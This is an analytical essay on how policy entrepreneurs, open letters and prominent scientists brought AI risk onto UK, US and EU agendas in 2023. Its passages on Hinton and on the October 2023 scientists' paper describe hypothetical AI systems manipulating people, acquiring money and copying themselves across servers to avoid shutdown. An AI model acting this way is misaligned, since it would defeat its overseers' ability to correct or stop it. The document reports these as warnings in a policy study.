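# Policy entrepreneurs and the rise of AI risk on government agendas in 2023

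## How a problem, a proposal and a political moment come together

Policy entrepreneurs are people or groups who put their own time, money or reputation into persuading a government to adopt a particular proposal. They may work inside or outside the government. Political scientists use the term to help explain why governments take up one problem but not another that looks just as serious.

In 2023 the dangers of the most advanced AI systems went from a specialist concern to a matter for presidents and prime ministers. The British government set up a taskforce, and then a state institute, to test AI models. The White House obtained promises from the leading companies and then issued an executive order. EU legislators worked on adding rules for general-purpose models to a law already under negotiation, and governments including those of the US and China signed a joint declaration at Bletchley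 Park in England. A fairly small group of scientists, company heads, ministerial advisers, nonprofits and their donors pushed for these steps. Their influence is harder to judge, because OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had already drawn politicians' attention to AI.

### Three streams and a window

Most research on the subject builds on the American political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book about the US federal government, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon borrowed from the "garbage can" model of organisations that Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen published in 1972. In that model, problems, solutions and decision-makers move through an organisation more or less independently, and decisions happen when some of them meet. In the extracts from his book that make up the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*, Kingdon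 says people often produce solutions without a particular problem in mind, for reasons such as keeping a job or expanding an office.

Kingdon applied this to government and distinguished three streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to believe need action. A change in a statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a sudden event can bring a condition to their notice. The policy stream consists of proposals circulating among specialists. The politics stream consists of the national mood, election results, changes of administration and pressure from organised interests. The three streams mostly develop independently. A policy window is a short period in which a government is ready to act, and coupling means joining a problem, a proposal and a political motive while the window is open.

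Suppose a new AI model alarms ministers. Some engineers have spent the past year devising tests for dangerous abilities in AI models, and the prime minister is looking for a subject on which the country can lead. None of these facts produces a policy by itself. An adviser couples the streams by persuading the prime minister that paying for the tests would both address the ministers' alarm and give the country a subject to lead on.

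Cairney (2018) stresses in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that advocates have to develop a proposal before policymakers take an interest in the problem, the reverse of the order a newcomer to politics expects. Policymakers can attend to very few problems at once, and their attention shifts suddenly. By the time they turn to a problem it is, in Kingdon's words, "too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Serious proposals take years or decades to mature, so their advocates have to prepare them in advance and then wait.

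Kingdon called this preparation softening up. He described a community of researchers, legislative staff, budget officials and analysts who try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers, in testimony and in draft bills. They revise proposals in response to objections and float them again. He compared the process to natural selection in a "primeval soup", where many ideas appear, most fade, and a few survive, often by combining with others. Softening up also prepares the audience, because officials are more willing to adopt something they have heard of before.

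*From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé's (2026) literature review for the Brookings Institution, gives three conditions for an idea to survive, which researchers have tried to make measurable. The proposal must be technically feasible, fit the prevailing values of the people who decide, and have an acceptable budgetary cost. Cairney's version of the value condition requires only that enough people in the relevant networks can live with the proposal, even if it is nobody's favourite. These conditions matter a great deal for AI because very different proposals can address the same fear. Stopping the development of powerful models and hiring a team to test them are both responses to the possibility that a model is dangerous, but testing costs a government far less and offends far fewer people.

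Events can open a policy window, though less reliably than journalists tend to assume. In *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, Petridou, Sparf and colleagues use Thomas Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or points to greater harm to come, affects or could affect a definable place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. ChatGPT fits this definition only in part. Its release was sudden, and ministers could try it on the same day as their voters, but there was no accident and no identifiable group of victims, and people disagreed about the greater harm to come. Signé reports that Birkland also found that focusing events do not open windows automatically. Much depends on whether organised groups are ready to use them.

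So someone had to define the problem that ChatGPT had revealed. Cairney separates uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge, from ambiguity, which exists when people can reasonably understand the same issue in several ways. More evidence reduces uncertainty but does little about ambiguity, which ends only when one description of the problem becomes dominant. Choosing which aspect of an issue to stress is called framing. In Cairney's standard example, anti-tobacco campaigners had strong science, but they also spoke of harm to children, put a figure on the economic costs and described smoking as an epidemic. The description also affects which part of government handles the problem. Tobacco belongs to a health ministry if it is seen as an epidemic and to a trade ministry if it is seen as a valuable crop. In 2023 people could describe AI as a source of discrimination, a threat to jobs, an industrial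 opportunity or a danger on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war, and each description suggested a different department and remedy.

There is some evidence that the way people describe AI affects whether their concerns reach politicians. Signé summarises a 2024 study by Schiff of social media and the US Congress, which found that public attention to AI led congressional attention only when people were discussing the economic side of the technology. Public discussion of AI ethics had no such effect, even though members of Congress were themselves paying more attention to ethics.

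Later researchers have split the window in two. In the model of Nicole Herweg and colleagues, which Signé also describes, a first coupling puts a proposal on the agenda and a second, in a separate "decision window", gets it through the formal process, where vetoes and party numbers matter. In a revision, Øvald (2024) argues that the first stage usually yields only a commitment to do something, which different people then have to bargain into a policy. Cairney describes how UK governments enthusiastically adopted "prevention" as an aim for public services, but the idea proved too vague to carry out in any simple way. Much of what governments announced on AI in 2023 was commitments, so a fair account has to follow each one for some years afterwards.

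### The people who do the joining

Kingdon thought that policy entrepreneurs could be found almost anywhere, including in elected or appointed office, interest groups and research organisations. In a passage quoted by Mintrom (2019) in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, he distinguished them by their "willingness to invest their resources – time, energy, reputation, and sometimes money" for the sake of some later return. Petridou and colleagues quote a shorter description by Kingdon, "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", which includes people who want a subject taken seriously but have no detailed plan for it.

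Petridou and colleagues themselves ask for more. In their account, which follows earlier work by Mark Schneider and Paul Teske, every entrepreneur in public life performs three functions:

- finding an unmet need and choosing a suitable solution for it;
- bearing the personal, political or economic risk of introducing that solution;
- building a team that will work to bring it about.

This standard is stricter than fame or seniority. A well-known professor who only signs a petition has done none of the three, except perhaps for taking a small risk to reputation, while a civil servant unknown outside the ministry may have done all of them.

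Mintrom insists that no policy entrepreneur works alone, and accepts that an organisation can count as one if it consistently trains and supports staff who promote new policies. Among the personal qualities he lists, credibility matters especially in a technical field, because ministers who cannot assess a claim about neural networks can still judge whether the person making it has built one. Credibility can come from expertise, a position in or near government, or a compelling personal history, and it depends on the audience.

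Some researchers distinguish policy entrepreneurs from "problem brokers", who work to have a condition recognised as a public problem and leave the solution to others. Cairney and Signé both take the term from Åsa Knaggård, and it describes some scientists alarmed about AI better than "entrepreneur" does. Signé also reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues (2025) that the largest technology companies have become "super policy entrepreneurs". They draw attention to some problems over others, offer their own products as solutions and pay for lobbying and research, so they are active in all three streams at once and have less need to wait for a window. Entrepreneurs do not always want change, and Edri-Peer, Costa Silveira and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy entrepreneurship on the street-level* that the same methods can be used to block a proposal.

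Cairney condenses a large literature on how policy entrepreneurs succeed into three habits. They tell a good story about the problem that connects the facts to decision-makers' values and beliefs; sending a busy minister ever more evidence may backfire. They have a workable solution ready before the problem gets attention. They also adapt to the kind of opportunity they face, which depends heavily on the size of the political system.

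Kingdon compared entrepreneurs in a very large system, such as the US federal government, to surfers waiting for a big wave, who may ride it skilfully but cannot create it. Cairney argues that in smaller settings an entrepreneur can be more like Poseidon, the Greek god who makes the waves. His examples are local: a Canadian municipality's emergency-management policy that depended on $100,000 of funding, the London congestion charge, for which the mayor both framed the problem and was the audience for it, and school policy in Texas, where the same key people were active in all three streams. Although the UK's national government is large, AI risk was a small subject within it at the start of 2023, so a few people with access to the prime minister may have been able to create an opening that nobody could have created in Washington. If Cairney is right, individuals should have made their own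 openings in the British cases and used openings made by others in the American ones.

Entrepreneurs can also shorten the years of softening up. They can leave an unsympathetic institution for a friendlier one, which is called "venue shopping", or import a solution that specialists elsewhere have already worked through. Cairney is cautious about imported solutions. Most countries agreed to the same measures in the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, but very few had the domestic conditions to carry them out, and in some almost nothing followed. A declaration on AI signed by dozens of governments could run into the same problem.

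The broadest evidence about strategies comes from *Wind(ow) of Change* (Frisch Aviram, Cohen and Beeri, 2020), a review of 229 articles on policy entrepreneurs published between 1984 and 2017. It identifies twenty strategies and sorts them by stage of the policy process. At the agenda-setting stage, entrepreneurs frame the problem, find a solution and shop for venues. The largest group of strategies is used when policy is drafted. It includes taking risks, using the media, networking inside and outside government, forming partnerships across sectors, and "salami tactics", which means dividing a large reform into small steps that each look harmless. Later strategies include demonstrating that the plan can work and taking part in its evaluation. Edri-Peer and colleagues report that 87 of the articles described individuals, 68 described groups and 74 described both, so only a minority dealt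 solely with individuals. Public-sector entrepreneurs were the subject of 114 articles, against 21 for nonprofits and 15 for private business, and only seven articles dealt with technology policy. The literature therefore has little on cases like those of AI in 2023, which involved company heads and donor-funded institutes.

A companion analysis by Frisch-Aviram, Beeri and Cohen, in *Entrepreneurship in the Policy Process*, examined whether entrepreneurs' choice of strategy depends on which stream dominates. Where politics and existing proposals dominated, entrepreneurs concentrated on shaping and implementing policy and spent less effort on identifying problems. Where the problem stream dominated, the researchers were surprised to find no link to any strategy. I would not rely heavily on these results, and neither review can show how much entrepreneurs matter, because both draw on articles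 about cases in which a scholar had already found an entrepreneur. Policies that arrived with nobody in particular pushing for them are missing from the sample.

### The trouble with a framework that fits everything

That gap is part of a wider complaint that the framework can be made to fit any outcome. In hindsight, every decision has a problem that it answered, a text that somebody had drafted and a willing politician. If no decision came, one can say that the window had closed. Cairney, who admires Kingdon, thinks that the flexibility that made the framework popular is also its weakness, and that most scholars apply it superficially. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited the framework, but only 334 whose abstracts stated that they applied or tested it. Even scholars who do apply it define its terms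 differently.

The entrepreneur is an especially easy explanation to invoke. Petridou and colleagues note that researchers often credit an energetic individual when institutions and interests fail to explain a change. Researchers have responded with shared hypotheses and with indicators for each stream. But after a roundtable in Dublin in 2024, participants were still asking for standard definitions and measures, according to a panel description published by the International Public Policy Association.

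Four questions make the framework harder to satisfy, and they suit the cases of 2023.

Kingdon's account requires a proposal to be ready before attention rises, and dates can show that it wasn't. A paper, prototype or draft clause from before ChatGPT's release is good evidence that the proposal was ready, while one from the spring of 2023 is weaker evidence. If officials invented a measure in the weeks before announcing it, either the measure didn't need "softening up", Kingdon's term for getting people used to an idea, or somebody had already done that work abroad.

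Policy entrepreneurs commit money or time to a cause, or risk their reputation for it. Money is the easiest to trace, through grants and company accounts. Time can be judged from years of work on a subject that had no audience. Reputation is harder to assess, because a scientist who issues a public warning can lose colleagues' respect but can also become famous. A person or group that did none of this is better called a "supporter" or "spokesperson".

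If an entrepreneur coupled a proposal to a government's motive, the proposal's wording, tests or thresholds should appear in the official text, or minutes and correspondence should show who introduced it. A meeting proves only access. Later recollections may be unreliable, because both advocates and their opponents have reason to exaggerate the advocates' influence, advocates when they speak to donors and opponents when they warn of capture.

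Whether governments would have done the same without a given adviser will always be a matter of judgement. That judgement is easier to make if one separates whether a government acted from how it acted. After ChatGPT, some response from London, Washington and Brussels was very likely. It was much less likely that the response would be a testing institute or a summit devoted to catastrophic risks, so an individual could make a difference to the form it took. Comparing governments also helps, because where they faced the same technology in the same months and chose differently, the technology alone cannot explain the choice.

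### Frontier AI, and the order of events

The spread of the term "frontier AI" was itself a success in framing. In the policy documents of 2023, it meant general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most capable then in existence. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, from writing code to answering questions on chemistry. Because the definition is relative, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was at the frontier that year but has long since fallen behind it. The term also excludes systems that can do serious harm without being near the frontier, such as facial-recognition systems and programs that rank job applicants. Participants in a meeting on frontier AI can therefore pass over these systems without anyone having argued that they are unimportant.

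The main events fall within twelve months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a pause |
| 24 April 2023 | The UK government announces £100 million for an AI taskforce |
| 1 May 2023 | News breaks that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton has left Google |
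| 4 May 2023 | Company heads meet Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 7 June 2023 | The UK government announces that it will host a summit |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the AI Act |
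| 18 June 2023 | The UK government names Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of its taskforce |
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House |
| 30 October 2023 | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments, companies and researchers meet at Bletchley Park |

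## Two open letters: the call for a pause and the statement on extinction

In the spring of 2023, two nonprofits tried to define what kind of problem advanced AI was. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but requested no measures. No leading company agreed to the pause and no government imposed one, but within four months of the CAIS statement, a prime minister had reposted it and the president of the European Commission had read it aloud to the European Parliament.

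### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has worked since 2014 on dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI scientists, and with the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign.

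In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), FLI first asked the companies for a public, verifiable halt joined by every important developer. If they did not act quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point was "now".

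The letter also listed measures for legislators, including new regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large stocks of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. These were fairly ordinary regulatory ideas, but the call for a pause was unusual. It was also unfinished by Kingdon's standard that a proposal must be ready before attention arrives. Fortune (2023) pointed out that FLI had not explained how anyone would verify a pause. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" also had no agreed meaning. FLI suggested in its FAQ that the pause could apply to training runs above a set amount of computation, and it published policy recommendations on 12 April, three weeks after the letter.

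It also offered a precedent. Biologists had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA until scientists and officials agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975. But those biologists stopped their own work, whereas most of the people whose work would have stopped in 2023 did not sign.

FLI gathered names through a form on its website. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the press embargo ended, and false names appeared on the list almost at once. Pirate Wires reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were at the top for a time. Altman's signature would have meant he was asking his own company to stop. FLI removed the false names and tightened its checks.

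The number of signatures grew from about 1,100 at launch to 31,810 on FLI's page. FLI says that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors signed, though most of the executives ran companies outside AI. Fortune (2023) reported that nobody from OpenAI had signed by 30 March. Elon Musk, the most famous signatory, brought the letter publicity and some suspicion. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, and that four experts cited in the letter had expressed concern about it.

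In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), a press release of 21 September, FLI listed the letter's results as a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. These all came after the letter, but also after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the EU law was already under negotiation. The most direct use of the letter that FLI named was by UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which cited it when urging member states to move faster on ethics principles they had already adopted. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, wrote in the same press release that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and that no new laws had passed.

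By then FLI's recommendations were closer to what a legislature might enact. FLI wanted developers to register large concentrations of computing power, undergo audits and obtain a licence before deploying powerful systems. Developers would get the licence only if they proved the systems safe.

### A sentence with no demand

The statement on extinction began with David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who proposed a single sentence instead of a longer letter. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers. If he is right, many experts may have been worried without knowing how many of their colleagues were too.

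The Center for AI Safety wrote in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it wanted to "open up discussion" and create common knowledge, so that people who were concerned would know that others were too. The one-sentence statement called for reducing the danger of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the *New York Times* that it was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that Hendrycks deliberately left out remedies because he thought a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message and divide people who agreed about the danger.

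CAIS also collected signatures differently, showing the text first to a few eminent scientists, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. The text then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed. Ministers and journalists saw it only after the names were in place. CAIS confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

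The extinction statement had just over 350 signatories on the day of its release, about a third as many as the pause letter had started with. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, along with Hinton, Bengio and several professors at Chinese universities. Gates signed too. His name and Altman's had both appeared falsely on the pause letter. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, also signed. No leader of Meta did, and neither did its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun.

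### Why the company heads signed the second text

Altman complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". That cannot fully explain why he didn't sign it, because he then signed the statement on extinction, which had no technical content. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) made the same observation and added that the new statement had at least dropped the "contentious pause business".

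Signing the pause letter was far riskier for a company head than signing the extinction statement. It was a promise that staff, investors and reporters could check the next day, and a company that stopped alone would lose ground to rivals that carried on. FLI acknowledged that companies might want to pause but feel competitive pressure to continue, and wrote that a joint public commitment would relieve that pressure. But one company still had to commit first. The letter's threshold put OpenAI at a particular disadvantage, because a developer whose best model was weaker than GPT-4 could keep training until it caught up. FLI responded to a similar worry about other countries by saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

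Signing the CAIS statement required no immediate change from anyone. It also fitted what the signatories were already doing. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May, and Altman had called for regulation before a Senate subcommittee.

Leaving out a demand therefore won CAIS the support of AI developers, whose warning was the hardest to dismiss because critics could not easily call them ignorant of their own product. It also kept the debate on whether the danger was real, where CAIS had a strong case, and away from how to verify a pause and whether rivals would use it to catch up, where FLI's case had been weak.

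However, the statement gave nobody a standard by which to judge the signatories or the governments that praised them. It also left others to propose remedies. A week before its release, Altman and two colleagues had already published their own suggestions, which included cooperation among the leading developers and an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. In Knaggård's terms, CAIS acted as a problem broker, whereas FLI also tried to supply the solution.

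The two camps were sometimes close on remedies. Altman had expressed support for government licences for the makers of the largest models, and by September FLI was also asking for licences, though on stricter terms. Neither text had mentioned licences. A joint appeal for licensing might have kept some of the company heads as signatories and committed them to a policy, but CAIS would have lost the signatories who agreed on little besides the danger.

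### From the statement to official speech

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, reposted the statement within about a day and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June his government announced that it would host a summit on AI. The timing suggests that the statement may have influenced this decision, though CAIS was reinforcing an existing interest, since the UK had announced £100 million for its AI taskforce five weeks before the statement appeared. The White House was more guarded. Asked about the statement, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, gave the general reply that the country had to mitigate AI's risks to seize its opportunities.

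The fullest official use of the statement on extinction came on 13 September, when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it word for word in her *2023 State of the Union Address* and attributed it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts". She then called for the EU to adopt its AI Act quickly and for governments to create a scientific panel on AI like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for policymakers. She also said the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups so that they could train their models.

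CAIS succeeded completely in getting its wording into an official text, but because that wording contained no proposal, its appearance in the speech is little evidence of influence on policy. The Commission had proposed the AI Act long before anyone drafted the statement, and the statement did not mention the panel either. Von der Leyen could also endorse the statement's warning about extinction and, a few minutes later, offer developers free computing time, which would have contradicted the pause letter but did not contradict the statement.

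### How little of it reached the public

Both organisations cited opinion polls. CAIS noted in its press release that 61 percent of Americans believed AI threatened humanity's future, and FLI reported in September that 80 percent did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. The first poll predates the statement and so cannot measure its effect. People can also agree that AI is dangerous but rarely think about it. Political scientists call the importance people give to an issue, compared with others, its salience, and the salience of AI has stayed low. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that around 60 percent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. But in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries on which problems mattered most, AI came below war, climate change, mental health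 and unemployment.

Evidence on the public debate in 2023 itself comes from Sweden. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched a newspaper archive for opinion articles mentioning AI between January 2000 and October 2023. They found 318 and kept the 74 that were really about the subject. Three academics divided these among themselves and judged whether risk was part of the main argument:

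| Main argument | Articles |
|---|---|
| No risk | 32 |
| Short-term risk, such as racial bias in facial recognition | 31 |
| Long-term risk, meaning hypothetical scenarios or threats to human existence | 11 |

The number of articles rose sharply from January 2023, but most of the growth in writing about risk concerned the short term. Academics wrote or co-wrote ten of the 11 articles on long-term risk. No politicians or computer scientists wrote any of them, and one mathematician was responsible for four. Sweden had unusually good access to the argument because FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, is Swedish and sometimes appears in the national media as an expert.

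The sample is small, and because only one coder read each article, we don't know how often the three coders would have disagreed. The study also cannot isolate the effect of either letter. One of its examples of a long-term article, which accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, dates from 18 February 2023, a month before FLI called for a pause. The study does show that extinction was a minority theme among Swedish opinion writers, even in the year when it reached the agendas of governments elsewhere.

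Search data support the same conclusion. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the CAIS statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. This is a rough measure, since someone alarmed by a news story might search for "ChatGPT" or not search at all, but a large public campaign would probably have caused some visible increase.

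The same researchers then tested 18 short messages directly in a survey of 1,063 people in the US on 20 and 21 October 2025. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling in each set. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating everything as important. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

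Messages about jobs came first. Messages about children also did well, and their results varied least across wordings. Existential risk scored lowest overall, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups. Its best reported result was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced ranking shows only that other messages did better, so warnings of extinction may still move people. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than writing to a member of Congress. Three messages are a small sample of a theme, and one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental-health score. The researchers work for organisations with an interest in mobilising people, though that gives them a reason to want the right answer. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab reported a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults that supports their finding. Of the harms it compared,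 human extinction did the least to make people willing to act.

### Why ministers listened

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the public's indifference with three findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. These findings come from research on other subjects, and the message test examined none of them, so they are only plausible explanations. Nuclear war is a difficult case for the theory, since the 1983 television film *The Day After* moved public opinion by depicting mass death. The researchers reply that viewers were familiar with pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

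The list of signatories gave elites reasons to respond that ordinary voters lacked. Ministers could use it to judge the warning, and it made speaking openly less risky for scientists and company staff. The statement also gave voters nothing to do, such as supporting a bill or boycotting a company. CAIS had not meant to leave the public out. Hendrycks told ABC, for its *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

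Low salience may even have helped at first. When the public pays little attention to an issue, officials and organised interests largely decide what happens, so in 2023 a few hundred signatories with access to them could have considerable influence. But if voters never pressed a government to adopt a priority, it can drop that priority without being punished at the polls, and a better-funded lobby can use the same access. For this reason, Trippenbach and colleagues expect US policy to favour faster development unless large numbers of people mobilise.

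### What the two organisations asked for later

FLI kept writing open letters, but its requests changed. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth organisation, in asking for three specific US policies on present and future harms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*. In February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former world leaders, in calling for long-term thinking about climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. In June 2025 it campaigned against a proposed federal block on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 the following month to remove the proposal from a budget bill, but FLI was one of many opponents, including several state governments defending their own powers.

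FLI's largest appeal came in the autumn of 2025. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". FLI's website later showed 134,015 signatories, more than four times the total for the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publicised the appeal in its *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, which listed five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from left and right among the early signatories. The newsletter described CAIS's own 2023 statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about the risks, which the new statement was meant to build on. Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement, which made no demands, has since told the Canadian committee that governments should slow or pause AI development internationally, if necessary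 by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. No government had enacted a ban on superintelligence by December 2026.

In the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026, FLI and a wide coalition wrote less about extinction and more about machines replacing people at work, unaccountable power, and the protection of dignity and communities. These themes are much closer to the ones that did well with American respondents. In the same month, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, took a modest step on family safety by directing state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

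## Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the authority of scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were the signatories of the statement on extinction whom ministers found hardest to ignore. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind systems such as ChatGPT. In 2023 both told governments that the technology they had helped to invent could end in catastrophe. Reputation was their main resource, and they used it differently. Hinton warned of the danger and mostly left remedies to others, while Bengio wrote proposals, testified, and later led an official scientific assessment.

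### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton was 75 and had worked at Google for ten years when the *New York Times* reported on 1 May 2023 that he had left. He thought the article implied that he wanted to criticise the company. He replied in a post, reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), that he had left to discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", which had "acted very responsibly". The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs?* quotes him telling *MIT Technology Review* that he could not do that while Google paid him. He added that even his praise of the company would be more credible if he no longer worked there.

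Hinton's resignation removed an obvious reason to discount his warning, since an employee who calls AI dangerous may be promoting the employer's product or attacking a rival's. The sacrifice was modest, however, because a celebrated scientist near the end of a career risks less than a young one. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton gave his age as part of the reason for leaving.

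Hinton had long assumed that computer models were inferior to the brain. He changed his mind because many copies of a digital model can run at once and share whatever any one of them learns, whereas a person can teach someone else quantum mechanics only slowly. He then reasoned that a system able to set its own subgoals would seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. If it were much more intelligent than people, it could get that control by manipulating them.

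Three days after the news broke, Royle (2023) reported in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked* that the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk all wanted Hinton's advice. Hinton had little to give them. He told the *Guardian*, "I'm not a policy guy," and regretted that AI had no remedy as simple as burning less carbon. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it, given the competition between companies and between countries. Like CAIS, he was acting as a problem broker. The Nobel Prize in Physics gave him a new platform in October 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported that he used it to repeat that AI systems might "decide to take over".

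### Bengio and Russell

Bengio had spent three decades at the University of Montreal and had no company to leave. He already had some experience of international policy, having helped to produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018 and later led a working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

Bengio described his change of view in August 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning, apparently without any new principle. He had expected human-level AI in "decades to centuries", but now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He signed the pause letter, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to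 make an AI agent controllable.

Bengio told TIME in 2023 that he and Hinton had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently, but their judgements did not stay independent for long. By August, Bengio was citing Hinton's point about how fast digital systems share knowledge.

Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people might lose control of superhuman AI. Bengio read the book before publication and understood the argument, but he thought the problem belonged to a distant future and carried on with his research. The book had still made the idea familiar to him by the time ChatGPT gave him a reason to act on it, a good example of what Kingdon called softening up.

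Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) told the senators that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when AI would reach broad human competence. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) described the problem as how humans can permanently keep power over entities more powerful than themselves.

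The hearing is weak evidence that scientists changed anyone's mind. Godsoe's *US Senate pt. II* quotes its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, as saying there that he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", but Sam Altman had already recommended an agency to the same subcommittee in May. The witnesses gave Blumenthal's position scientific backing, but Congress had not created such a regulator by December 2026. Bengio worked more closely with the UK government, joining the advisory board of its AI taskforce in September.

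### What the scientists proposed in October

By the autumn Bengio had a programme, and Hinton put his name to it. About a week before the Bletchley summit, they and 22 colleagues published a short paper, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023). Their co-authors included Russell, three professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

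They argued that companies were racing to build systems that could plan and act on their own, and that nobody could reliably give such systems the right goals. A system with the wrong goals might win people's trust, acquire money, or copy itself across servers to avoid being shut down. They also argued that people could hand over control without AI seizing it. If AI is cheaper and faster than human workers, companies and armies that insist on checking its decisions will lose to those that don't.

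Their demands on governments rose with the capability of the system:

| Systems | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Frontier systems in development | Require registration and incident reports, protect whistleblowers, monitor the use of supercomputers, and test models for dangerous abilities before release |
| Systems with hazardous capabilities | Set safety standards that depend on capability, make companies show that risks are acceptable, and hold them liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented |
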